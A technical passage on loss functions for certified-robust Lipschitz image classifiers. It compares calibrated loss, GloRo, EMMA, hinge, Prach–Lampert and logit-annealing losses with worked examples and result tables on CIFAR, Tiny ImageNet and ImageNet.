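Halving the offset would put the midpoint at ε, but the experiments give no reason to do so. Losch tried 11 values between 0.1 and 0.3 in place of ε in the offset, leaving ε unchanged in the formula for σ. Raising the value in the offset from the standard 0.15 to 0.2 increased the small CIFAR-10 network's certified accuracy at 36/255 from 61.4% to 62.0%, but reduced its accuracy from 77.6% to 76.2%. The midpoint is twice that value, so this network trained with a midpoint of 0.4, almost three times the tested radius. Leads are usually smaller on new images than on training images, which may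 be why a midpoint above the target radius helps.

### Slack

The probability p sets how heavily the loss punishes an example that violates the margin. In the two-class form with offset, an example exactly on the decision boundary has a loss of

ln(1 + e^(ε/σ)) = ln(1 + (1 − p)/p) = ln(1/p).

This is 6.9 for p = 0.001, 2.3 for p = 0.1 and 0.9 for p = 0.4. When p is large, training can leave a mislabelled or unusual image on the wrong side of the boundary with little added loss, but when p is small, it will bend the boundary around such an image if the network can. Losch and colleagues call this tolerance slack, after the term for permitted violations in support vector machines, an older family of margin classifiers.

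More slack also makes the slope gentler. For ε = 0.15, the slope 1/σ is 14.6 with p = 0.1, 30.6 with p = 0.01 and 46.0 with p = 0.001. The slope depends logarithmically on p, although Losch and colleagues describe it as inversely proportional to p. Reducing p from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶ therefore only doubles the slope. The slope is inversely proportional to ε, however, so doubling the target radius halves it if p stays the same.

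The published slopes do not match the printed formula. For ε = 0.15 and p = 0.001, the paper reports 50.7 instead of 46.0. Its slopes on Tiny ImageNet agree to within 0.1 with a version that puts p/2 in each tail:

1/σ = ln((1 − p/2)/(p/2)) / ε.

The printed formula fails for some values of p used in the experiments, which go up to 0.8. At p = 0.75 and ε = 0.15, it gives σ = −0.137, and a negative scale would reward wrong predictions. The version with p/2 gives a slope of 3.4, as reported. But the published settings do not all fit this version. For two CIFAR-10 networks, the listed p = 0.15 and the reported slope of 11.6 fit the printed formula instead. On the crescents, the reported slope of 235.3 would require a p of about 10⁻¹⁵ with p/2 in each tail, not the stated 10⁻¹².

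A developer who copies a published p should therefore check which formula the code uses and compare the resulting slope with the reported one. The derivations here use the printed formula, but the experimental results below keep the paper's values of p and its reported slopes.

### Guarantees from probabilities

Calibration ties probabilities to distances, so we can read a certificate from the probability of the predicted class. If a two-class network without the offset assigns its prediction a probability of q, we can invert the logistic function to get the certified radius:

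|f(x)|/L = σ ln(q/(1 − q)).

With σ = 0.0217, a probability q of 0.9 certifies a radius of 0.048, 0.99 certifies 0.100 and 0.999 certifies 0.150. The common target of 36/255 requires q to be at least 0.9985. The certificate should be computed from the logits rather than from q, because in 32-bit arithmetic q rounds to exactly 1 once the radius exceeds about 0.38, and the formula then gives an infinite radius.

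With several classes, let c be the predicted class and let d_i be its normalised lead over class i. If we apply softmax to these leads without the offset, class c has probability q = 1/(1 + Σ e^(−d_i/σ)). Each term of the sum is at most (1 − q)/q, so every d_i is at least σ ln(q/(1 − q)), and the formula still gives a lower bound on the radius. If all nine other classes are equally close, it underestimates the radius by σ ln 9, or 0.048. This guarantee applies only to the calibrated probability, not to an ordinary softmax of the raw logits.

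We can also ask how far the probability can fall nearby. Moving the input by r lowers the normalised score by at most r, which multiplies (1 − q)/q by at most e^(r/σ). The two-class probability therefore stays at or above

1 / (1 + ((1 − q)/q) · e^(r/σ)).

A prediction with a probability of 0.999 keeps a probability of at least 0.909 within a distance of 0.10, at least 0.600 within 36/255 and at least 0.5 within 0.15. A bound based only on the steepest slope of the probability is much weaker. That slope is 11.5, so the bound would allow a fall of 1.15 over a distance of 0.10, which is uninformative because a probability can't fall by more than 1.

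### Guarantees from the loss

In the two-class form with offset, an example that is misclassified or has a certified radius below ε has a normalised margin below ε, and so a loss above ln 2. If a share a of the examples is uncertified in this sense, the mean loss is at least a · ln 2. Therefore

uncertified share ≤ mean loss / ln 2.

The mean loss must exclude the penalty λL². If the mean loss is 0.10, at most 14.4% of the sample is uncertified, so certified accuracy on that sample is at least 85.6%. A misclassified example has a loss of at least ln(1/p), which is 6.91 for p = 0.001, so by the same argument at most 1.4% of the sample is misclassified.

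The first bound is often loose. One example at a normalised margin of −ε has a loss of 13.81, about as much as 20 examples at the edge of the margin. Even if every example had a certified radius of 1.2ε, the mean loss would be 0.224, and the bound would allow 32% of them to be uncertified at radius ε. When the mean loss reaches 0.693, the bound is 100% and gives no information.

Because the multiclass form doubles the offset, dividing the mean loss by ln 2 now gives an upper bound on the share of examples that are not certified at radius 2ε. An example that is not certified at ε has some d_i below ε, so its loss exceeds ln(1 + e^(ε/σ)) = ln(1/p). Dividing the mean loss by ln(1/p) therefore bounds the share not certified at ε. With a mean loss of 0.5 and p = 0.001, that share is at most 7.2% of the sample. If the program puts p/2 in each tail, the divisor is ln(2/p).

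These bounds hold only for the sample on which we measure the loss, so a low training loss does not guarantee certified accuracy on new images. On a test set, we can count the certificates directly. The bounds do show that a sufficiently low value of this loss guarantees high certified accuracy on that sample, which isn't true of ordinary cross-entropy when L is unlimited.

### Two crescents

The two crescents are a clean test because a classifier can separate them perfectly with a radius of 0.15. Losch and colleagues generated 2,000 training points and trained seven-layer networks with MinMax activations. They compared CLL with GloRo, which uses L to set the required lead but keeps s at 1. The table gives results for four target margins, with the slopes from Losch's thesis.

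| Required gap 2ε | Certified with CLL | Slope with CLL | Certified with GloRo | Slope with GloRo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% | 352.9 | 100% | 145.0 |
| 0.3 | 100% | 235.3 | 96.5% | 12.8 |
| 0.4 | 98.6% | 176.5 | 92.9% | 11.8 |
| 0.5 | 94.5% | 141.2 | 80.1% | 4.0 |

At the true gap of 0.3, GloRo produced a boundary that was too smooth to keep all points at the required distance. When the required gap was 0.5, which no classifier can achieve for every point, GloRo's boundary became almost a straight line. CLL's boundary kept following the crescents. An ordinary network without a Lipschitz limit had a slope of about 176,000 and no certified points.

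In another experiment, Losch kept the required gap at 0.3 and varied the slack. Certified accuracy rose from 90.2% with p = 0.75 to 98.8% with p = 0.25, 99.7% with p = 0.01 and 99.9% with p = 0.0001. With p = 0.25, the slope was 13.0, almost the same as GloRo's 12.8, but CLL's certified accuracy was 2.3 percentage points higher. The steeper slope therefore accounts for only about 1.2 points of CLL's 3.5-point advantage at this gap.

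These points have no wrong labels and the classes do not overlap, so extreme strictness does no harm, but the best values of p for photographs were much larger.

### Results on images

Losch and colleagues then replaced the loss in several existing training programs with CLL and compared the results. They chose ε and p for each network to match or exceed the earlier version's accuracy, and averaged the CLL results over nine runs. 4C3F, 6C2F and 8C2F are small soft-constrained networks, named after their numbers of convolutional and fully connected layers. LipConv-20 has 20 layers and XL has 85, and both use hard constraints. Each cell gives the earlier result first and the CLL result second, in percent.

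| Collection | Network and earlier method | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4C3F, GloRo | 77.4 → 77.3 | 59.6 → 61.4 | 24.8 → 29.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6C2F, GloRo | 77.0 → 77.6 | 58.4 → 61.3 | not reported → 27.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipConv-20, SOC | 76.3 → 77.4 | 62.6 → 64.2 | 36.0 → 36.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | XL, CPL | 78.5 → 78.8 | 64.4 → 65.9 | 33.0 → 38.1 |
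| CIFAR-10 | XL, SLL | 73.3 → 73.0 | 65.8 → 65.5 | 51.3 → 51.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipConv-20, SOC | 47.8 → 48.2 | 34.8 → 35.1 | 15.8 → 18.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | XL, CPL | 47.8 → 47.9 | 33.4 → 36.3 | 12.6 → 21.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | XL, SLL | 46.5 → 46.9 | 36.5 → 36.6 | 23.3 → 23.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 8C2F, GloRo | 39.5 → 39.8 | 23.9 → 25.9 | 9.0 → 10.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet | LipConv-20, SOC | 31.7 → 32.6 | 21.0 → 26.0 | 7.5 → 15.5 |

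This report uses an accuracy of 77.3% for 4C3F, the average of the paper's nine individual runs, although the paper's main results give 77.6%. The paper also reports a gain of 3.5 points for LipConv-20 on Tiny ImageNet at 36/255, but its own figures differ by 5.0 points.

Most of the gains at 36/255 are between 1.5 and 5 points. The standard deviation between CLL runs was at most 0.3 points at this radius, so variation between runs is unlikely to explain them. The 0.3-point gain for LipConv-20 on CIFAR-100 is too small to mean much. At 108/255, some gains are much larger, including 8.9 points for XL with CPL on CIFAR-100. That network used a training radius of ε = 1.0, more than twice the largest radius tested, so its gain may come partly from training for a larger margin.

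CLL brought no real improvement to the XL network with SLL layers. The earlier training program already used a loss by Prach and Lampert with an offset and a fixed scale, which is almost equivalent to CLL when L is fixed at 1. This supports the explanation that the gains come from the relation between the scale, the offset and L, so recalculating the scale adds little if a training program already sets that relation well.

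Losch and colleagues trained 4C3F on CIFAR-10 with CLL and GloRo at the same six radii, which separates the effect of the loss from that of the training radius. They tested each network at the radius it was trained for. At ε = 0.15, CLL certified 60.6% of images and GloRo 58.8%. At 0.5, the figures were 37.0% and 35.9%, and at 1.25 they were 17.4% and 16.9%. CLL certified more images at every radius, by at most 2 percentage points.

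L has little influence on these results, although the paper's title mentions large Lipschitz constants. The CLL versions of 6C2F and 4C3F had largest pairwise constants of 709 and 72, but both had a slope of 11.6 after scaling, and their certified accuracies at 36/255 differed by only 0.1 points. CLL also did not always increase the slope, although Losch and colleagues suggest that it does. For 6C2F, the published GloRo network had a slope of 15.8, compared with 11.6 for the CLL network, yet the CLL network certified more images.

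CLL also made small networks more competitive in 2023. On Tiny ImageNet, an 8C2F network with 4.3 million parameters, trained with CLL, reached 33.5% accuracy, with 25.3% certified at 36/255 and 13.8% at 108/255. LBDN, a hard-constrained design with 39 million parameters, had reached 33.4%, 24.7% and 13.4%. Newer networks such as LipNeXt have since surpassed these results.

### Choosing ε and p

On CIFAR-10, more slack raised certified accuracy up to a point. Losch trained 4C3F with ε = 0.15 and values of p from 0.01 to 0.8. Accuracy fell from 80% to 68% as p increased, while certified accuracy at 36/255 peaked at 61.9% with p = 0.4, where the slope was 9.2. Demanding a strict margin for every training image apparently produces a boundary that fits those images too closely for many new ones to be certified. On the crescents, by contrast, the smallest p gave the best result.

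The choices of ε and p interact. Losch trained 8C2F on Tiny ImageNet with 25 combinations, one run each, and found that a larger ε with a smaller p could improve both accuracy and certified accuracy. With ε = 0.5 and p = 0.05, accuracy was 37.1%, and certified accuracy was 25.7% at 36/255 and 12.0% at 108/255. With ε = 0.75 and p = 0.005, the figures were 37.5%, 26.0% and 12.0%. These gains are small, and only the gain in accuracy stands out from the variation between runs. Nine runs of the same network with another setting had a standard deviation of 0.1 points in accuracy and 0.3 in certified accuracy at 36/255.

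Grouping the 25 runs by slope makes the pattern clearer. The following pairs have nearly the same slope but different values of ε and p.

| Slope | ε | p | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 36.2% | 25.9% | 12.8% |
| 6.0 | 1.0 | 0.005 | 35.5% | 26.0% | 12.9% |
| 11.8 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 40.3% | 25.2% | 8.7% |
| 12.0 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 39.5% | 25.5% | 10.4% |
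| 24.4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 44.2% | 21.8% | 4.2% |
| 24.0 | 0.25 | 0.005 | 43.4% | 23.2% | 6.5% |

Networks with similar slopes have similar results, even when their ε differs by a factor of two. Doubling the slope from about 6 to 12 changes accuracy by 4 points, while changing ε and p at a constant slope changes accuracy by less than 1 point. At the two steeper slopes, the larger ε slightly lowers accuracy but produces noticeably more certificates at 108/255.

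The formula of the loss explains this pattern. Each exponent in the multiclass loss, (2ε − d_i)/σ, equals 2ε/σ − d_i/σ. The first term is the offset in scaled logits. It equals 2 ln((1 − p)/p), or 2 ln((1 − p/2)/(p/2)) in the version that fits the reported slopes, so it depends only on p. The second term depends on the slope 1/σ. Choosing ε and p is therefore the same as choosing a slope and an offset. With p/2 in each tail, the offset is 5.9 for p = 0.1 and 12.0 for p = 0.005. In the table, the second network of each pair has the larger offset.

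The ε that gives the best certificates at a given radius may therefore be quite different from that radius. At 36/255, or 0.141, the highest certified accuracy among the 25 runs was 26.0%, for networks trained with ε = 0.75 and 1.0. The runs with ε = 0.15, close to the tested radius, reached at most 22.5%. Their slopes were all at least 19.6 because the largest p in the grid was 0.1. LipConv-20 reached 26.0% on the same dataset with ε = 0.15 and p = 0.3, which gave a slope of 11.6. A developer can start with ε at the target radius, but should try values of p well above 0.1 before concluding that this ε is too small.

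## Other losses that ask for a margin

The calibrated loss is one of several used to train classifiers for certified robustness. Most of the others also use the required lead, √2 L ε, which certifies a radius of ε. They differ in how strongly they push the logits apart before an image reaches that lead, and in whether they keep pushing afterwards.

As a running example, suppose L is 1, ε is 0.25, and an image has logits of 1.0 for the correct class and 0.7 and 0.1 for the others. The classifier labels the image correctly with a lead of 0.3, which gives a certified radius of 0.212. Certifying the prediction at ε would require a lead of 0.354.

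### Raising the other logits

In Lipschitz-margin training, Tsuzuku and colleagues add the required lead to every wrong logit before the softmax. If M_i is the correct class's lead over class i, the loss is

ln(1 + Σ e^(√2 L ε − M_i)).

In the example, the logits of the wrong classes become 1.054 and 0.454. The second class now has the largest logit, and the loss is 0.969, compared with 0.764 for plain cross-entropy.

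If L is not fixed, training can lower this loss by increasing the leads or by reducing L. To see how the two balance, suppose there are two classes and we multiply all logits by k. Each exponent becomes k(√2 L ε − M). If every training image has the required lead, all exponents are negative and a larger k always lowers the loss. If the average lead is below the required lead, the best k is zero, which makes the classifier constant. Between these cases, the best k is finite. The best slope therefore depends on the data, and a larger ε makes it gentler. Tsuzuku and colleagues note that constant functions become optimal when ε is extremely large.

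If L is fixed at 1, the optimiser cannot adjust k, and the default scale is too large, as it is for plain cross-entropy. With two classes, raising the correct logit lowers the loss at a rate of 0.59 for an image on the decision boundary, 0.50 for one with exactly the required lead, and 0.41 for one with twice that lead. Training therefore gives little more weight to images that still need a larger lead than to those that don't.

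### Adding a temperature

Prach and Lampert solve this problem by subtracting an offset u from the correct logit and dividing all logits by a temperature t:

t · ln(1 + Σ e^((u − M_i)/t)).

The factor t in front keeps the gradient for the correct logit between 0 and 1. With a small t, the gradient is close to 1 until the lead approaches u, and falls quickly to zero beyond it. For networks with L = 1, they usually set u = √2, which corresponds to a radius of 1, and t = 1/4.

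If L is fixed and every pairwise constant is √2 L, this loss equals the multiclass calibrated loss multiplied by t, with u = 2√2 L ε and t = √2 L σ. The usual setting corresponds to ε = 0.5 and σ = 0.177. If L is free, the two losses are no longer equivalent, because u and t stay fixed as L changes. The optimiser can then satisfy any offset by enlarging the weights, without improving any certificate.

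Prach and Lampert trained the same small network on CIFAR-10 with five values of the offset u and changed t in proportion. The first column gives the radius each offset corresponds to, u/√2.

| Radius set by the offset | t | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0625 | 1/64 | 79.8% | 45.3% | 16.7% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
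| 0.25 | 1/16 | 77.4% | 63.0% | 47.6% | 33.0% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 1/4 | 70.4% | 62.6% | 55.0% | 47.9% | 22.2% |
| 4 | 1 | 59.8% | 55.5% | 50.9% | 46.5% | 30.8% |
| 16 | 4 | 48.2% | 45.2% | 42.2% | 39.4% | 28.6% |

The best offset corresponds to a radius between about 1.8 and 4 times the tested one, but the steps between settings are too coarse to say more. Because u and t changed together, we can't tell which matters more. With the same architecture, certified accuracy at 108/255 ranges from 3% to 48% depending on the loss alone.

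### Hinge loss and HKR

As t approaches zero, the loss of Prach and Lampert becomes a hinge loss. With the required lead as its offset, it is

max(0, √2 L ε − M),

where M is the lead over the strongest rival. Brau and colleagues derive it directly from the definition of certified accuracy. In the example it equals 0.054. Its gradient raises the correct logit and lowers the second one at full strength, and ignores the third. Once an image has the required lead, the gradient is zero.

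The training radius should be larger than the tested one, because new images usually have smaller leads and stopping exactly at the required lead leaves no reserve for them. Leaving L free causes a worse problem, because a constant classifier is then optimal. Its logits are all equal, so L, M and the loss are zero. Dividing the expression by √2 L removes this solution, because rescaling the logits then doesn't change the loss.

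HKR, named after the hinge and the Kantorovich–Rubinstein formula for the Wasserstein distance, adds a reward for the average margin. For two equally common classes and a score f, it minimises the average of

−y f(x) + λ · max(0, m − y f(x)),

where m is the desired margin. Raising the score of an image inside the margin lowers this loss at a rate of 1 + λ, and beyond the margin the rate is still 1. With λ = 10, an adjustment that brings one image closer to its certificate is worthwhile only if it takes the same amount of margin from fewer than 11 safe images. A large λ therefore makes HKR behave like a hinge loss, while a small λ brings back the Wasserstein limit, in which the average margin can be large although many predictions are wrong. HKR also needs a fixed L, since otherwise the first term has no lower limit.

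### An abstention class

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, turned certification into a classification problem. Their GloRo networks have an extra class, written ⊥, which means that the network abstains. If j is the predicted class and K_ji is the pairwise constant of classes j and i, the extra logit is

f_⊥ = max over i ≠ j of (f_i + K_ji ε).

The logit of the abstention class ⊥ is the highest value any other class's logit could reach, relative to the predicted class's logit, after an input change of size ε. If the predicted class has the largest logit, the prediction is certified. Training uses ordinary cross-entropy, and ⊥ is never the correct label. In the example, with K_ji = √2, the abstention logit is 1.054, so the network abstains, and the loss is 1.164.

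GloRo can reduce the Lipschitz bound L when L is not fixed in advance. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary 6C2F network had a bound above ten million, compared with 15.8 for the GloRo version.

GloRo has a weakness when the network misclassifies an image and the correct class comes second. The abstention logit is then the correct logit plus K_ji ε, so raising the correct logit also raises the abstention logit. In the two-class version of the example, the gradient with respect to the correct logit has size 0.71 just on the correct side of the decision boundary but only 0.29 just on the wrong side, so the loss gives a stronger push to enlarge a tiny correct lead than to correct a narrow error.

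Leino and colleagues obtained better certified accuracy with a second version, GloRo-TRADES. It adds λ times a divergence between the class probabilities with and without the abstention class to the plain cross-entropy. If q is the probability of abstaining, adding the extra class multiplies every other probability by 1 − q. The divergence, with the plain network's probabilities as the reference distribution, is therefore −ln(1 − q). (The paper prints the two distributions in the other order, which would make the divergence infinite.) The loss becomes

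−ln p − λ ln(1 − q),

where p is the plain network's probability for the correct class. With λ = 1 this is exactly the first GloRo loss. The second version therefore only adds a way to weight certificates against accuracy.

### An offset for each competing class

GloRo's abstention logit depends on one rival class at a time. Hu and colleagues (2023) found that this rival often changes when there are many classes. During the first 100 passes through Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the rival differed from the one in the previous pass for more than 30% of images. On CIFAR-10 the figure was about 10%. The next pass may therefore undo the progress that training made against one rival.

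Their loss, EMMA (Efficient Margin Maximization), gives every wrong class its own offset:

ln(1 + Σ e^(K_yi r_i − M_i)).

Here r_i is the image's current certified radius against class i, M_i/K_yi, clipped to between 0 and ε. In the example, r is 0.212 for the second class, so its logit rises by 0.3 and ties with the correct class's logit. For the third class, the radius is 0.636 before clipping, which exceeds ε, so its logit rises by the full 0.354. The loss is 0.947.

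The program treats r_i as a constant when it computes the gradient. Otherwise the offset would cancel the lead for every rival whose current radius is between 0 and ε, and the loss would not train the model to increase that lead. However, the loss no longer measures progress. With two classes, it stays at ln 2 ≈ 0.693 from the decision boundary to the required lead, even though the gradient keeps a size of 0.50. A developer therefore has to monitor certified accuracy instead of the loss.

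The offset is zero for a rival that is ahead of the correct class, as in plain cross-entropy. For a rival against which the image is already certified, the loss term is the same as in Lipschitz-margin training with pairwise constants. If L is free, an image that is barely correct does little to reduce L, because r_i multiplies K_yi. Hu and colleagues found that using full offsets from the start gave worse results overall and led to underfitting unless they used weaker data augmentation or a smaller ε. They also raised ε gradually, from a tenth of the tested radius to twice that radius halfway through training.

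### Less reward for safe images

Some losses reward larger leads without limit. Certificate regularisation, for example, subtracts γ · max(0, M) from the cross-entropy. With two classes and γ = 0.5, this term has a larger gradient with respect to the lead than cross-entropy does for every correctly classified image. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, criticise the term for the sudden jump in its gradient at the decision boundary and for its emphasis on images that are already safe. They also plot its gradient growing to infinity, but that gradient is taken with respect to the probability, whereas the gradient with respect to the lead is constant at γ.

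Their alternative, logit annealing, starts from the loss of Prach and Lampert and adds a factor that shrinks as the probability p of the correct class grows:

−T (1 − p)^β ln p.

The probability p includes the temperature T and the offset ξ. The usual settings are T = 0.75, ξ = 2 and β = 5. With two classes, the factor cuts the gradient from 0.50 to 0.07 when the lead equals the offset. At smaller p, it can strengthen the gradient, for example by about a third at p = 0.1.

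The offset must therefore be well above the required lead, or training stops increasing the lead too early. With the usual settings, two classes and L = 1, the factor starts to weaken the gradient at a certified radius of about 0.67, almost five times the usual standard of 36/255.

Lai and colleagues support the idea with a theorem that a network of limited complexity cannot have a low margin loss on all training images. But their bound on complexity is too loose to be useful here, so the case for annealing rests on the experiments. The bound is the average Euclidean length of the images multiplied by L and divided by the desired lead. A uniformly medium-grey CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 28, so for L = 1 and a lead of 2 the bound is 14. The theorem's lower limit on the loss is the error rate minus twice this number, which is negative, and the loss can never be negative anyway.

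In one of these, on CIFAR-100, certificate regularisation raised the median certified radius from 0.258 with cross-entropy to 0.275, and annealing raised it to 0.284. The variance of the radii rose from 0.073 with cross-entropy to 0.100 with certificate regularisation, but only to 0.080 with annealing.

### A separate term for the input margin

Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, keep the cross-entropy and add a term for the certified radius itself. This radius is the smallest of the ratios d_i = M_i/K_yi, but a minimum has a gradient for only one rival. They replace it with a smooth version:

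R = −(1/t) ln Σ e^(−t d_i).

R is never larger than the true minimum, and with C classes it is at most ln(C − 1)/t smaller. The loss adds λ g(R), where g is a decreasing function, to the cross-entropy of correctly classified images only. The shape of g determines whether this term still contributes a gradient beyond the target radius.

With t = 10, R is 0.211 in the example, close to the true value of 0.212, and nearly 99% of the gradient concerns the second class. But with 200 classes, the same t could make R too small by up to 0.53, almost four times the usual target radius. A very large t avoids this error but brings back the dependence on a single rival class.

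R depends on the computed constants K_yi, so Fazlyab and colleagues also developed a tighter way to bound them. For one hidden layer, G · ReLU(Wx), we can write ReLU(z) as z/2 + |z|/2. The Lipschitz constant is then at most

‖GW‖/2 + ‖G‖ · ‖W‖/2,

which is never larger than the usual product ‖G‖ · ‖W‖. For the two-branch network that computes |x|, GW is zero, so the new bound is 1, the true constant, instead of 2.

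### The losses side by side

The first table shows the main losses on the running example. In the last two rows, the offset is the required lead, 0.354, and the temperature is 1/16, as in the second row of Prach and Lampert's experiment. The last three columns show how fast the loss falls when we raise the correct logit or lower one of the others.

| Loss | Value | Raise correct logit | Lower second logit | Lower third logit |
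|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.764 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| Lipschitz-margin training | 0.969 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| GloRo | 1.164 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| EMMA | 0.947 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Hinge | 0.054 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Prach and Lampert | 0.076 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Logit annealing | 0.013 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.00 |

The loss values are not comparable because they have different units. With a small temperature, almost all of the gradient is on the second class. The third class is already 0.636 away, but the first four losses still put some of their gradient on it. If L is free to vary, four of the losses also fall as L falls, at a rate of 0.35 for the hinge loss, 0.22 for Lipschitz-margin training, 0.20 for EMMA and 0.12 for GloRo.

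The second table shows how the gradient for the correct logit changes with the lead, for two classes and the same L and ε.

| Loss | Misclassified (lead −0.354) | Just correct (lead just above 0) | At the required lead (0.354) | Twice the required lead (0.707) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| Lipschitz-margin training | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| GloRo | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
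| EMMA | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | drops from 1 to 0 | 0 |
| Prach and Lampert | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.003 |
| Logit annealing | 1.00 | 1.08 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

### What changing only the loss achieves

Many papers introduce a loss together with a new architecture, so their headline gains combine the effects of both. In the comparisons below, the network stays the same and the loss changes. Hu and colleagues compared GloRo-TRADES with EMMA on a plain convolutional network and on LiResNet, their residual design. Lai and colleagues trained LiResNet and their own BRONet, which consists mainly of orthogonal layers, with and without logit annealing. Each cell gives the earlier result first, in percent.

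| Collection | Network | Change | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | EMMA | 71.7 → 72.5 | 58.8 → 59.2 | not reported |
| CIFAR-10 | LiResNet | EMMA | 79.6 → 80.4 | 66.2 → 66.3 | not reported |
| CIFAR-100 | Convolutional | EMMA | 53.4 → 50.6 | 34.0 → 35.0 | not reported |
| CIFAR-100 | LiResNet | EMMA | 57.8 → 54.2 | 37.3 → 37.8 | not reported |
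| Tiny ImageNet | Convolutional | EMMA | 42.2 → 40.0 | 26.6 → 27.4 | not reported |
| Tiny ImageNet | LiResNet | EMMA | 45.8 → 43.6 | 28.8 → 30.0 | not reported |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet, medium | Annealing | 80.5 → 81.2 | 68.9 → 69.7 | 42.7 → 40.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet, large | Annealing | 53.6 → 54.3 | 40.2 → 40.2 | 19.2 → 20.3 |
| ImageNet | LiResNet | Annealing | 47.3 → 47.8 | 35.3 → 36.6 | 16.9 → 18.7 |
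| ImageNet | BRONet | Annealing | 48.8 → 49.3 | 36.4 → 37.6 | 17.5 → 19.6 |

In this table, EMMA raises certified accuracy by at most 1.2 points, although the paper's main results give 30.3% instead of 30.0% for LiResNet on Tiny ImageNet. On the two datasets with many classes, it also lowered accuracy by 2.2 to 3.6 points. EMMA may therefore have moved these networks along the usual trade-off between accuracy and certified accuracy instead of improving it, and a larger λ in GloRo-TRADES might have had a similar effect. The architecture mattered far more. When both were trained with EMMA, LiResNet's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 7.1 points higher than the convolutional network's.

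Annealing helped most on ImageNet, where accuracy and certified accuracy both rose for both networks. On CIFAR-10, it reduced certified accuracy at 108/255 for the medium BRONet but raised it by 1.1 points for a LiResNet trained with additional generated images. Lai and colleagues raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at 36/255 from 35.3% to 37.6%, and the new loss accounts for 1.3 of these 2.3 points. That loss changes the offset and the temperature as well as adding the annealing factor, so these comparisons don't show how much the factor itself contributes.

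### Which loss to use

For a fixed L, the loss of Prach and Lampert is the natural starting point, because one setting controls the lead it encourages and the other, a temperature, controls how abruptly it stops rewarding a larger one. Lipschitz-margin training, GloRo and EMMA have no temperature, so with L = 1 they keep rewarding larger leads long after an image is safe.

If the Lipschitz constant L is free to change during training, the loss has to include the current bound on L. The calibrated loss does this and lets the developer choose the slope, while in GloRo and EMMA the data determine the slope. HKR and losses with a fixed offset are unsuitable in this case, and a hinge loss works only if the margin is divided by L.

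EMMA is a reasonable choice when there are many classes and L is free, provided the developer also watches accuracy. The ImageNet results support adding logit annealing, which Lai and colleagues combined with EMMA.

If only one radius matters, a hinge loss or a small temperature keeps training from focusing on much larger radii. The offset should still correspond to more than the required radius. In Prach and Lampert's experiment, an offset corresponding to twice the tested radius would have been a sensible first guess for a radius of 36/255, but too low for a radius of 1.

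## Certified accuracy reached, and what holds it down

Changing only the loss usually shifts certified accuracy by a percentage point or two. Better architectures, larger networks and, above all, additional training images have raised it more. Even so, the best Lipschitz network on CIFAR-10 certifies 81.7% of test images at a radius of 36/255, and the best on ImageNet certifies 41.2%.

### Current results

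The table compares the two strongest recent designs, BRONet (2025) and LipNeXt (2026). Some versions were also trained on images generated by a diffusion model, a program that learns to produce new images resembling an existing collection. All radii are Euclidean.

| Collection | Network | Parameters | Generated images | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
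|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68 million | no | 54.3% | 40.2% | 29.1% | 20.3% |
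| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 57.4% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68 million | yes | 61.6% | 49.1% | 37.7% | 27.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | BRONet | 75 million | no | 41.2% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3% | 37.6% | 27.9% | 19.6% |
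| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% | 30.3% | 21.6% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0% | 41.2% | not reported | not reported |

In 2021, a network with Cayley layers, trained without generated images, reached 61.4% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255. LipNeXt reaches 73.2% under the same conditions, so five years of work on layers, losses and network size added about 12 points.

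At a radius of 108/255 on CIFAR-10, a 2022 network with almost-orthogonal layers still has the best certified accuracy among networks trained without generated images. Its certified accuracy is 49.0%, but its ordinary accuracy is only 71.6%. Hu and colleagues also trained a separate LipNeXt model for a radius of 1 on ImageNet. It has an ordinary accuracy of 41.0% and a certified accuracy of 22.4%, compared with 14.2% certified for an earlier LiResNet.

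### Where the gains came from

The published comparisons allow a rough separation of the causes. The next table gives changes in certified accuracy at 36/255, in percentage points.

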